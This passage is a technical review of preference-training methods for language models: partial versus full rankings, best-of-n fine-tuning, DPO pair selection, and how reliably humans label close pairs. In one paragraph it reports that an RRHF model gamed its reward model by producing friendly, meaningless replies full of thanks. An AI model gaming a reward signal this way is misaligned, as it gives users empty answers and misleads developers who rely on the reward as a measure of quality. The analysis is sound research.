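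Wang and colleagues also argue that a ranking loss tolerates labelling errors better than the usual reward model loss, which tries to give all the probability to the response that the labeller chose. This is partly right, because a mislabelled pair stops affecting training under the hinge loss once the two scores cross, whereas the reward model loss keeps pushing them further apart. But they also say that the hinge loss "allows minor deviations", which is true only of the size of the loss, because the gradient is as strong for a violation of 0.01 as for one of 0.7.

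### The hinge loss on the five candidates

The table gives the hinge loss, summed over pairs, for each partial ordering and for two full rankings. It also shows the net push on each score in the first training step. Each misordered pair pushes the better response's score up by one unit and the worse response's score down by one.

| Ordering | Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
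| Human first | 1.1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct label first | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E | 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ E ≻ D | 2.4 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −4 | +1 |

With the correct label first, only D contributes to the loss, because it outscores A by 0.5, C by 0.3 and B by 0.1. The hybrid adds 0.4 and 0.2, the margins by which B and C outscore the human answer. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E adds nothing to this, since its two extra judgements match the model's current order. A labeller who reverses those two judgements raises the loss from 1.5 to 2.4. The extra 0.9 comes entirely from two pairs that nobody could reliably rank, and part of its effect is to raise the score of E, a wrong answer.

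The pushes also show a weakness in putting the human answer first. This ordering lowers the correct answers, B and C, exactly as much as it lowers the wrong answer, D. Its main effect is to raise A, which the SFT loss already does.

The harm done by close pairs depends on the kind of labelling error. If the labeller in effect chooses at random for each close pair, the four possible rankings have losses of 1.5, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.4, which average 1.95. This average is 0.45 above the hybrid's loss, and the difference equals half the score gap between B and C plus half the gap between D and E. Over many prompts, random verdicts therefore draw the scores of close responses together, which is roughly appropriate for a real tie. Consistent errors are more dangerous. For example, a ranker that always prefers the longer of two similar responses would teach the model to write longer responses.

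### Accuracy on textual entailment

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on samples of 2,000 to 20,000 examples from e-SNLI, a set of about 549,000 entailment questions with human explanations. They kept the samples small because expert annotations are scarce in many fields. The table shows accuracy on 9,824 test questions. For the columns marked "flipped", they enlarged the pool of candidates by having GPT-4 reverse the meaning of some explanations. The accuracies in those two columns come from the first version of the paper.

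| Training | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Average | 2,000, flipped | 5,000, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.45 | 85.56 | 87.33 | 87.94 | 84.57 | – | – |
| Similarity (full) | 81.01 | 86.69 | 86.53 | 86.38 | 85.15 | 86.19 | 86.43 |
| GPT-3.5 (full) | 82.20 | 86.62 | 85.02 | 86.71 | 85.14 | 85.29 | 85.30 |
| Human first (partial) | 80.70 | 87.11 | 87.06 | 86.26 | 85.28 | 86.80 | 85.81 |
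| Correct label first (partial) | 81.97 | 87.27 | 88.16 | 87.97 | 86.34 | 87.12 | 87.88 |
| Hybrid (partial) | 82.86 | 87.47 | 87.33 | 87.73 | 86.35 | 87.74 | 87.81 |

Ranking helps most when data is scarce. With 2,000 examples, every ordering beats SFT, by 3.3 to 5.4 points. With 20,000 examples, only the correct-label-first model is still ahead of SFT, by just 0.03 points, or three questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that SFT does well with more data partly because it learns artefacts of the dataset, in which one can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

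The gain over SFT does not come purely from ranking, because the SFT model was trained on one response per prompt, while the ranked models were trained on five, including one from the stronger GPT-3.5. A fairer baseline would run SFT on all the responses with the right label, but the table does not include one.

Averaged over the four sample sizes, the two partial orderings that use labels beat both full orderings by about 1.2 points. This is more than the test's sampling error, which is roughly half a point for the difference between two models. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because the table gives no spread over repeated runs. The accuracy of the GPT-3.5 ordering falls by 1.6 points when the data doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, then recovers when it doubles again. It's hard to see why more data would lower accuracy, so differences of a point or so may be partly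 due to chance.

With only 2,000 examples, flipping explanations mattered more than the choice of ordering, adding 3.1 to 6.1 points. With 5,000 examples, it slightly helped the two orderings that use labels and hurt the other three. The extra responses may have been useful only to a ranker that could reliably identify the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. Accuracy stopped improving after three or four, and they suggest that noise in the ranking may be the reason.

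### Did leaving pairs unordered cause the gain?

Wang and colleagues say partial orderings do better because a full order is hard to agree on, which may make training unstable. Their comparison can't establish this, because the full and partial orderings came from different sources. The two best partial orderings used the dataset's own labels, which are nearly always right. The similarity ranking didn't use labels directly, and GPT-3.5 had to infer which labels matched.

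A full ranking from a weaker judge can be wrong about clear pairs as well as close ones. Suppose the similarity ranking is A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C ≻ E, because D's explanation happens to share more wording with the human answer than C's does. The hinge loss is 1.2, lower than the 1.5 for the correct order, because the ranker and the model both wrongly place D above C. Training would push down C, a right answer, and nothing in the loss would move D below it. Leaving close pairs unordered would not fix this, because C and D are a clear pair.

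Some of the orderings extend others, however, which allows a cleaner comparison. The hybrid contains every judgement in the human-first ordering and also ranks right model answers above wrong ones. If the human answer always comes first, the similarity ranking also contains the human-first ordering and adds an order among the four model answers. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each addition.

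| Starting point | Judgements added | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human first | Right model answers beat wrong ones | +2.16 | +0.36 | +0.27 | +1.47 | +1.07 |
| Human first | Order of model answers by similarity | +0.31 | −0.42 | −0.53 | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| Correct label first | The human answer beats right model answers | +0.89 | +0.20 | −0.83 | −0.24 | +0.01 |

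Only the judgements based on labels helped at every sample size. Ordering the model answers by similarity made no clear difference, even though it added six pairs per prompt. The human-first ordering leaves the most pairs unordered, yet it does about as well as the full rankings. On this evidence, the accuracy of the added judgements matters much more than whether the ordering is full or partial. Unreliable comparisons seem to help little, which supports half of the argument for partial orderings, but there is no sign here that they do much harm.

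A direct test would start from the hybrid ordering and use similarity only to break ties within each group. The resulting full ranking would have the same information about labels, so any loss of accuracy would be due to the extra order. Wang and colleagues did not run this experiment. Liu and colleagues come closer in their GraphDPO paper, which compares a strict-list loss with one that skips ties, using the same correctness signal for both. They cite RESCUE as support for the view that strict lists often don't fit the data, but they did not include it among their baselines. There doesn't seem to be a published replication of RESCUE's experiments.

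### Human judgements of the explanations

Accuracy measures only whether the label is correct, so Wang and colleagues also had an annotator compare the models' responses to 100 test questions, judging both the label and the quality of the explanation. The table shows how the correct-label-first model did against each alternative.

| Compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b without training | 76% | 4% | 20% |
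| SFT only | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Similarity (full) | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Correct label first, flipped | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The 47 to 35 result against SFT is weak evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The result against the similarity ranking is somewhat stronger, with a split that chance would produce about one time in twenty. There was also only one annotator, and another person might have given different verdicts.

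The models in this comparison also had different amounts of training data, because Wang and colleagues chose the most accurate version for each method. Going by the accuracy table, the correct-label-first model was trained on 10,000 examples, the SFT model on 20,000 and the similarity-ranking model on only 5,000. These differences make the result against SFT more impressive, but they also make the comparison between partial and full orderings harder to interpret.

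### Questions about several documents

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a second task, answering a question from several Wikipedia passages, only one of which contains the answer. Language models tend to do worse on this task when that passage is in the middle, and Wang and colleagues hoped that ranking would help. They produced five candidates per question by showing Llama-2-7b one passage at a time, the passage with the answer once and distractors four times. A candidate counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Usually at most one would, so the ordering often amounts to one best response and four others.

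Training used 1,000 questions and only the ranking loss, because there were no human explanations to use for SFT. The table shows accuracy on 665 test questions, grouped by the position of the passage that contains the answer.

| Passages | Position of the answer | Base model | Correct label first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1st | 45.64 | 44.88 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 3rd | 34.19 | 42.44 | +8.25 |
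| 5 | 5th | 43.05 | 53.43 | +10.38 |
| 5 | Average | 40.96 | 46.92 | +5.96 |
| 10 | 1st | 46.41 | 35.72 | −10.69 |
| 10 | 5th | 27.17 | 33.43 | +6.26 |
| 10 | 10th | 42.95 | 55.11 | +12.16 |
| 10 | Average | 38.84 | 41.42 | +2.58 |

The averages improve, but with ten passages, accuracy falls from 46.41% to 35.72% when the answer is in the first passage. The drop is about 71 questions, far too many to be chance. According to the first version of the paper, the trained model often answers by copying text, particularly from the last passage. This likely explains the drop, since such copying would help when the answer is at the end and hurt when it is at the beginning.

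Wang and colleagues say that ranking improved the U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy is lowest when the passage containing the answer is in the middle. Ranking did raise accuracy there, which copying from the last passage can't fully explain. But with ten passages, the gap between the best and worst positions grew from 19.2 to 21.7 points, so the model did not become less sensitive to position. The marking method may also have encouraged copying, since both the training labels and the test would reward a response that reproduces a passage containing the reference answer.

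The experiment didn't include a full ordering, so it doesn't show whether full or partial orderings work better. It does show that an easily applied rule can order nearly every pair of responses correctly and still teach the model an unwanted habit.

### Training only on consistent rankings

Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, tested using fewer but more reliable comparisons, with the same judge throughout. He collected responses from seven models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came top in all five rankings, and only 20.2% of the bottom responses came bottom in all five.

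Devine suggests that GPT-4 is inconsistent when responses are hard to tell apart. If three models name "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi" as the capital of France, most judges will agree on the best and the worst answer, but if all three say Paris in slightly different words, any ranking is close to arbitrary.

He measured the agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model separately on all the prompts and on the 75%, 50% and 25% ranked most consistently. For each prompt, he used only the responses with the best and worst combined ranks. MT-Bench is a chat test that GPT-4-Turbo marks out of ten, with scores here averaged over six languages. Belebele is a multiple-choice test in twelve languages that needs no judge.

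| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| All prompts | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |

The models trained on the three filtered sets all scored higher on both tests than the model trained on the full set, and the smallest filtered set had a quarter of the data. Devine also trained a model on a random half of the prompts. In all six languages, it scored lower than the model trained on the most consistent half. The benefit therefore came from choosing consistent prompts, not just from training on less data.

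The gains on MT-Bench are small, as Devine acknowledges, and the judge on that test is closely related to the one that ranked the training data. The Belebele scores avoid this problem but are erratic. They drop from 66.2% to 60.2% and then rise to 66.9% as the filter gets stricter, which suggests something other than consistency had a large effect on individual runs.

Devine's filter also differs from a partial ordering because it discards whole prompts, whereas RESCUE would keep the prompt and drop only the doubtful pairs. For example, a set of seven responses might have an obvious best and worst, while GPT-4 ranks the other five in a different order each time. Kendall's W could then be low enough for the filter to remove the set, even though the best and worst responses, the only pair that training would use, are clear. Devine notes that it might be simpler, and perhaps more effective,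 to check the consistency of the top and bottom responses directly.

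## The case for using only the best response or a single pair

Devine trained only on the top- and bottom-ranked responses to each prompt. Many developers do the same, and some keep only the best. If close pairs are unreliable, as the argument for partial orderings holds, the safest pair is the one with the widest gap. A judge who often confuses neighbours in the ranking will rarely confuse the best and worst responses. For example, if the quality of five responses follows a normal distribution, the best and worst will be 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, while neighbours will be only 0.5 to 0.7 apart.

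Using fewer responses also takes less memory. A loss over a whole list needs the scores of every candidate at once. Yuan and colleagues used six responses per prompt in most of their RRHF experiments and could fit at most one prompt at a time on each 80-gigabyte GPU. DPO on a single pair needs two responses per prompt, and SFT on the best response needs one.

### Best-of-n fine-tuning

Best-of-n fine-tuning has no comparison in its loss at all. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, gave the method its usual form, which repeats three steps:

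1. Sample K responses from the current model for each of 2,048 prompts.
2. Score them with a reward model and keep the best response to each prompt.
3. Run SFT on the responses that remain.

The improved model then generates the next batch, and the process repeats until the average reward stops rising. If the reward model scored B highest among the five entailment candidates, B would be the only training example, and the order of the other four would not matter.

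Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B with the HH dialogues. With 32 samples per prompt, RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 after SFT to 2.29. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method, reached 2.08. Human raters preferred RAFT's answer in 66 of 100 comparisons and PPO's in 14, though the lead shrank to 44 against 32 when PPO had a weaker penalty for drifting from its starting point. RAFT loads one model at a time, while PPO needs four loaded at once. This affected the comparison because PPO ran out of memory and had to be trained by updating a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model.

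Extra samples bring diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that the best of K samples can beat the average by at most an amount proportional to √(log K), so going from 8 samples to 32 raises this limit by only 29%. In a test at a lower sampling temperature, rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 for 8, 16 and 32 samples.

There is some evidence that models trained with ranking losses learn mostly from the best response. Yuan and colleagues found that the average reward of their RRHF models was close to that of the best response in each training list. One Alpaca model averaged −1.02, compared with −0.95 for the best responses, and a model that saw only the dataset's own two responses averaged −1.31, compared with −1.28. Although removing the ranking loss lowered the reward somewhat, they call RRHF a "best-of-n learner". This fits the results for PRO, where plain SFT gained more than PRO did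 from a better top response.

Relying on the top score is risky because the score may be wrong. When Yuan and colleagues drew fresh samples during training, the reward jumped to 0.34, but the model had learned to produce friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks. That run used a ranking loss on all pairs, and best-of-n fine-tuning would, if anything, depend more on the responses the scorer rates highest.

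### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, responses are often scored only as right or wrong. Best-of-n fine-tuning then keeps every right answer and is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The main alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that also uses the wrong answers. GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Among the five entailment candidates, the three right answers would get about +0.8 each and the two wrong ones about −1.2 each. In effect, this trains on the grouped ordering {A, B, C} ≻ {D, E}, so comparing the two methods tests whether training on the wrong answers helps.

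*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with four samples per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT++ is a version of RAFT that limits the size of each update and corrects for changes in the model since it generated the samples.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
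|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes, in pairs | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO's lead over RAFT++ is under one point on both models. RAFT++ learned faster at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations as its outputs became less varied. Xiong and colleagues think wrong answers help mainly by preserving that variety. They also found that prompts with only wrong answers seriously hurt a simpler reinforcement learning method, and that much of GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring those prompts.

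A more recent experiment, reported in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), had very different results. It used the same prompts and checking program for both methods on an artificial counting task. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 67.3% without training. The curated prompts are those the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

| Prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
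|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers barely improved on the base model, even though Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune this method and none to tune GRPO. One likely reason is that correct answers come mostly from easy prompts. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the check came from hard prompts, and GRPO gained most on hard problems.

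The age of the samples also matters. Chaudhry's fine-tuning drew all its samples from the base model before training. Sampling from the latest model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the curated prompts. GRPO drew new samples 300 times, so stale data could explain more of the remaining gap, and the wrong answers less of it. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, RAFT resampled at every iteration, which may be why it came so much closer to GRPO. Chaudhry's evidence covers only one task and one small model, but it gives good reason not to expect much from a single pass over a model's own best answers.

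The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning alongside GRPO because GRPO makes poor use of correct answers that rarely appear.

### Which pair to keep

The other economical choice is to sample several responses, score them, and run DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that builds open models, describes a typical procedure, in which a judge model scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. A prompt stays in the data only if its best response scores above 6 and its worst scores at least 2 points lower than the best. When several responses share the lowest score, up to two of them are used as rejected responses.

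In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the best response with the worst and increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 on four models. They found no steady improvement, and in some cases a decline, even though with more samples the best response gets better and the worst gets worse. To find out why, they took seven responses to each prompt: the ones with the highest and lowest reward, and those closest to the mean μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs.

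The best results usually came from choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, about 3 points higher than with the usual pair of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ + σ, which is also good, gave only 34.63%. None of the pairs made a model worse than it was after SFT, so training on pairs with a narrow gap seems more wasteful than harmful.

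Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They recommend choosing the best of all n samples and rejecting the worst of a random five. With this rule, more samples did improve results, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it would average only 1.2σ below the mean, and reaching 2σ would take the worst of 25 to 30. The rule's success suggests that the rejected response should be clearly worse but not an outlier, and that its exact position matters less.

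Training on a single pair saves memory but still requires generating and scoring all the samples. It may also waste some of them, since Zhao and colleagues gained almost 12 points by using every losing response instead of one. Their single pair matched the highest-scoring response with the lowest, so a better choice of pair might have narrowed the difference, but probably wouldn't have closed it.

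### The chosen response or the gap

If most of the value lies in the best response, the quality of the rejected one should hardly matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue roughly this. They show that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, the model with the lowest DPO loss is:

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · [p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

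With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, p_ref and p_rejected cancel, leaving p_chosen, which is also the target of SFT on the chosen responses. In experiments, changing the rejected responses made little difference, while better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was held constant.

However, the equivalence with SFT depends on β. When β is low, small differences between the chosen and rejected responses can have large effects. For example, if a kind of response is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected, its weight before normalisation is multiplied by 1.5 when β is 1, but by about 58 when β is 0.1.

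In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found cases where only the contrast between responses helped. They removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
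| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker models made the Llama models worse, but learning the difference between a weak response and a weaker one made them slightly better. The effect was larger in a toy experiment. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in its examples. Pan and colleagues' formula treats each response as a separate item, so it can't describe this kind of generalisation.

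Geng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without using a judge to score the answers. Its average score on 11 benchmarks matched that of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had GPT-4o score responses from much larger models. They conclude that as long as the chosen response is not much worse than what the model can already write, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most.

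This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses help even when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stays constant. The two groups may have studied different ranges of response quality, since a model can learn from imitating a response well above its own level but not one below it. Either way, the best response and the single pair are not interchangeable, because only the pair is useful when no response is better than the model's own.

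### Do models learn the order at all?

A more radical objection is that detailed rankings are wasted because training doesn't teach the model to rank. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, using both total and length-normalised log-probabilities.

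Four public chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had a length-normalised accuracy of 53% to 54% on preference pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, barely above chance. Their accuracy on total log-probabilities was 40% to 42%, probably in part because preferred responses tend to be longer.

For comparison, they calculated the accuracy that perfect training would give. If a fraction α of raters prefer response w to response l, the ideal model satisfies:

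p(w | x) / p(l | x) = [p_ref(w | x) / p_ref(l | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer w and β is 0.1, the last factor is about a million, enough to overcome most mistakes in the reference model. Depending on the model, the median accuracy over a range of β was 73% to 98% with length normalisation and 93% to 99% without. This standard is harsh because it assumes perfect training on AlpacaFarm's preferences, which the models' developers had not necessarily used.

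A second experiment avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on the HH data and checked the rankings of the training pairs themselves. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

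DPO trains the log-ratio score, so every pair begins with a loss of 0.69, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by c, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below −log σ(βc). For A and D in the entailment example, c is 1, so with β = 0.1 the loss must fall below 0.64. If c were 10, it would have to fall below 0.31.

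### Why BRIO and RRHF give higher figures

Models trained with hinge ranking losses do much better on this measure.

| Model | Training | Pairs in the test | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | SFT | best and worst of its own summaries | 54.80% |
| BART | BRIO | the same | 79.63% |
| Alpaca | SFT | human preferences in HH | 45.13% |
| Alpaca | PPO | the same | 46.03% |
| Alpaca | RRHF | the same | 61.75% |
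| Four chat models | DPO or reinforcement learning | AlpacaFarm preferences | 53–54% |

BRIO and RRHF directly train the length-normalised log-probability, without a reference model, so the training target is close to what the test measures. RRHF's hinge loss applies only to misranked pairs, whereas DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

The pairs also differ in difficulty. In the BRIO test, the better summaries had an average ROUGE-1 score of 54.0 and the worse ones 33.5, whereas human preference pairs are often much closer. The reward model that ranked RRHF's training data matched the human labels in only 68.49% of cases, so RRHF's 61.75% is not far below the reward model's accuracy.

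Even BRIO did not teach the model anything close to a full ranking. Liu and colleagues also had the model rank 16 summaries from another system, PEGASUS. The correlation between its ranking and the ROUGE ranking rose from 0.12 to 0.28, a real improvement but still weak. A model can apparently learn to tell the best candidates from the worst without learning to order the ones in between well.

### Better responses without better ranking

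The RRHF results show that a model can improve its responses without learning to rank. PPO raised Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, while its ranking accuracy hardly changed. One version of RRHF reached the same reward with an accuracy almost 16 points higher, but its better ranking brought no visible benefit when people compared the two models' answers. They preferred RRHF's in 27 cases and PPO's in 25, and called 48 ties.

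A model can also get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them. In BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could pick good summaries from a list but could no longer write them. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in DPO training, but as the model moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

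This can happen because ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities of two texts that someone else supplied, and the model might never produce either one. In the entailment example, training could shift the model towards other good answers without changing the order of A and D.

Ranking ability matters more when the model has to choose among candidates as it writes. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial texts and selects the one with the highest score at the end. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of texts kept from 4 to 100, the ROUGE-1 score of ordinary BART fell from 44.29 to 42.79, because the search found more bad summaries that BART rated as highly probable. The BRIO model's score rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

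## How reliable are orderings from human labellers?

How detailed an ordering is worth collecting depends on how finely labellers can distinguish responses. The question format also matters, because some formats require distinctions that labellers can skip in others.

### What each format asks for

The simplest task for labellers is to choose the better of two responses. In a graded pair, they also say how much better it is. Given a longer list, they can pick the best response, rank the top k, or rank everything. They can also pick the best and the worst, which determines the order within five of the six pairs among four items, as *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) points out. In the table, "decisions" means the largest number of head-to-head choices a perfectly efficient labeller would need.

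| Format | Ordered pairs from 5 responses | Decisions | Ordered pairs from 9 responses | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, graded or not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Best and worst | 7 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Top 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Full ranking | 10 | 7 | 36 | 19 |

By this count, a full ranking yields a lot for the labeller's effort, although its extra decisions tend to be the hardest. Reading also takes up much of a labeller's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and only 9% longer when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Further judgements may therefore add little time once a labeller has read the responses.

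Labellers seem to be more reliable when they pick the best and worst items from a set than when they score items one at a time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the first method significantly more reliable for the same number of annotations, though their labellers judged the intensity of sentiment, not model responses.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

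For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to some 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses per prompt. The labellers first scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The ranking screen encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and dropped the tied pairs. Tied responses still formed pairs with the rest of the list, so InstructGPT's reward model in effect learned from a partial ordering wherever a labeller declared a tie. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response in a list of nine could appear in eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs together and averaging the loss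 over them.

The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs, where labellers could also choose a tie.

These averages leave the main dispute open. Two labellers would agree 72.6% of the time if each were right 84% of the time on every pair, or if they agreed 95% of the time on half the pairs and chose at random on the other half. A partial ordering could remove most of the noise in the second case by leaving out the randomly labelled pairs, but in the first case there would be no particular pairs to leave out.

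Llama 2's data gives a better idea of which case is closer to the truth. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), using pairs instead of longer lists mainly to cover more varied prompts. Labellers chose the better response and rated how much better it was. The table shows how often each of Meta's two reward models agreed with the labellers' choices on its own test set.

| Labeller's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
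|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

At the lowest grade, the reward models did little better than chance. The labellers may have been nearly guessing, or the reward models may have missed differences that people could see. Meta's developers say that human agreement was also higher for more distinct pairs, but they do not give figures by grade. The lowest grade became more common as the model improved, so close pairs are likely to be a growing problem for developers who keep collecting data on better models.

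### Do people agree less on close pairs?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this directly in a small experiment. Ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, although it fits the pattern in Llama 2. A tie the second time counted as a change, so random answers would match the first choice less than 50% of the time. Even the slight preferences therefore probably contained some information.

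Differences in taste between labellers can't explain the changes, because each labeller's verdicts were compared with their own earlier ones. Even for strong preferences, about a quarter of the verdicts had changed three days later.

On close pairs, people often disagree about whether there is a difference at all, rather than about its direction. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five labellers judged 120 pairs of answers. When two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner in 63% of cases. When both picked a winner, their agreement was good, with an average kappa of 0.68. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

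People may also agree more on bad responses than on good ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean-speaking labellers scored responses from 1 to 5 and gave the same score 52.2% of the time. Agreement was highest for the lowest score and fell steadily towards the highest. GPT-4 shows a similar pattern in Devine's results, choosing the bottom response more consistently than the top one. This is a problem for methods that train only on the best response, because choosing between several good responses may be one of the less reliable judgements in the list.

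Agreement rates broken down by position in a human ranking are hard to find. Labellers probably make more mistakes in the middle of a list, where responses tend to be closest in quality, but the Korean scores suggest that the top of a list of mostly good responses could be just as uncertain.

### How often do people choose a tie?

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Of about 1.8 million votes there, 18.7% were ties, and in another 17.0% the voter rated both answers bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The tie rate was 18.0% in the memory study, 41% (39 of 96 comparisons) in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), and 56% when Song and colleagues' annotators compared PRO's answers with the dataset's.

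Labellers declare ties more often when the models they compare are evenly matched. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a median tie rate of 11.4% for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% for pairs with nearly equal win rates. A single model's responses to one prompt are often even closer in quality, so ties might be more frequent still in the lists used for training.

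A longer list offers more chances for a tie. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), 83% of human rankings contained at least one tie. The labellers ranked prompts by how realistic they seemed and agreed poorly with each other, so the share of rankings with ties could be much lower when people rank responses.

Some developers remove the tie option to make labellers look harder for differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did so for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five labellers judged each pair, using three grades of preference in each direction. In 22% of pairs, the labellers' grades still averaged roughly zero, which is effectively a tie, and Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of training.

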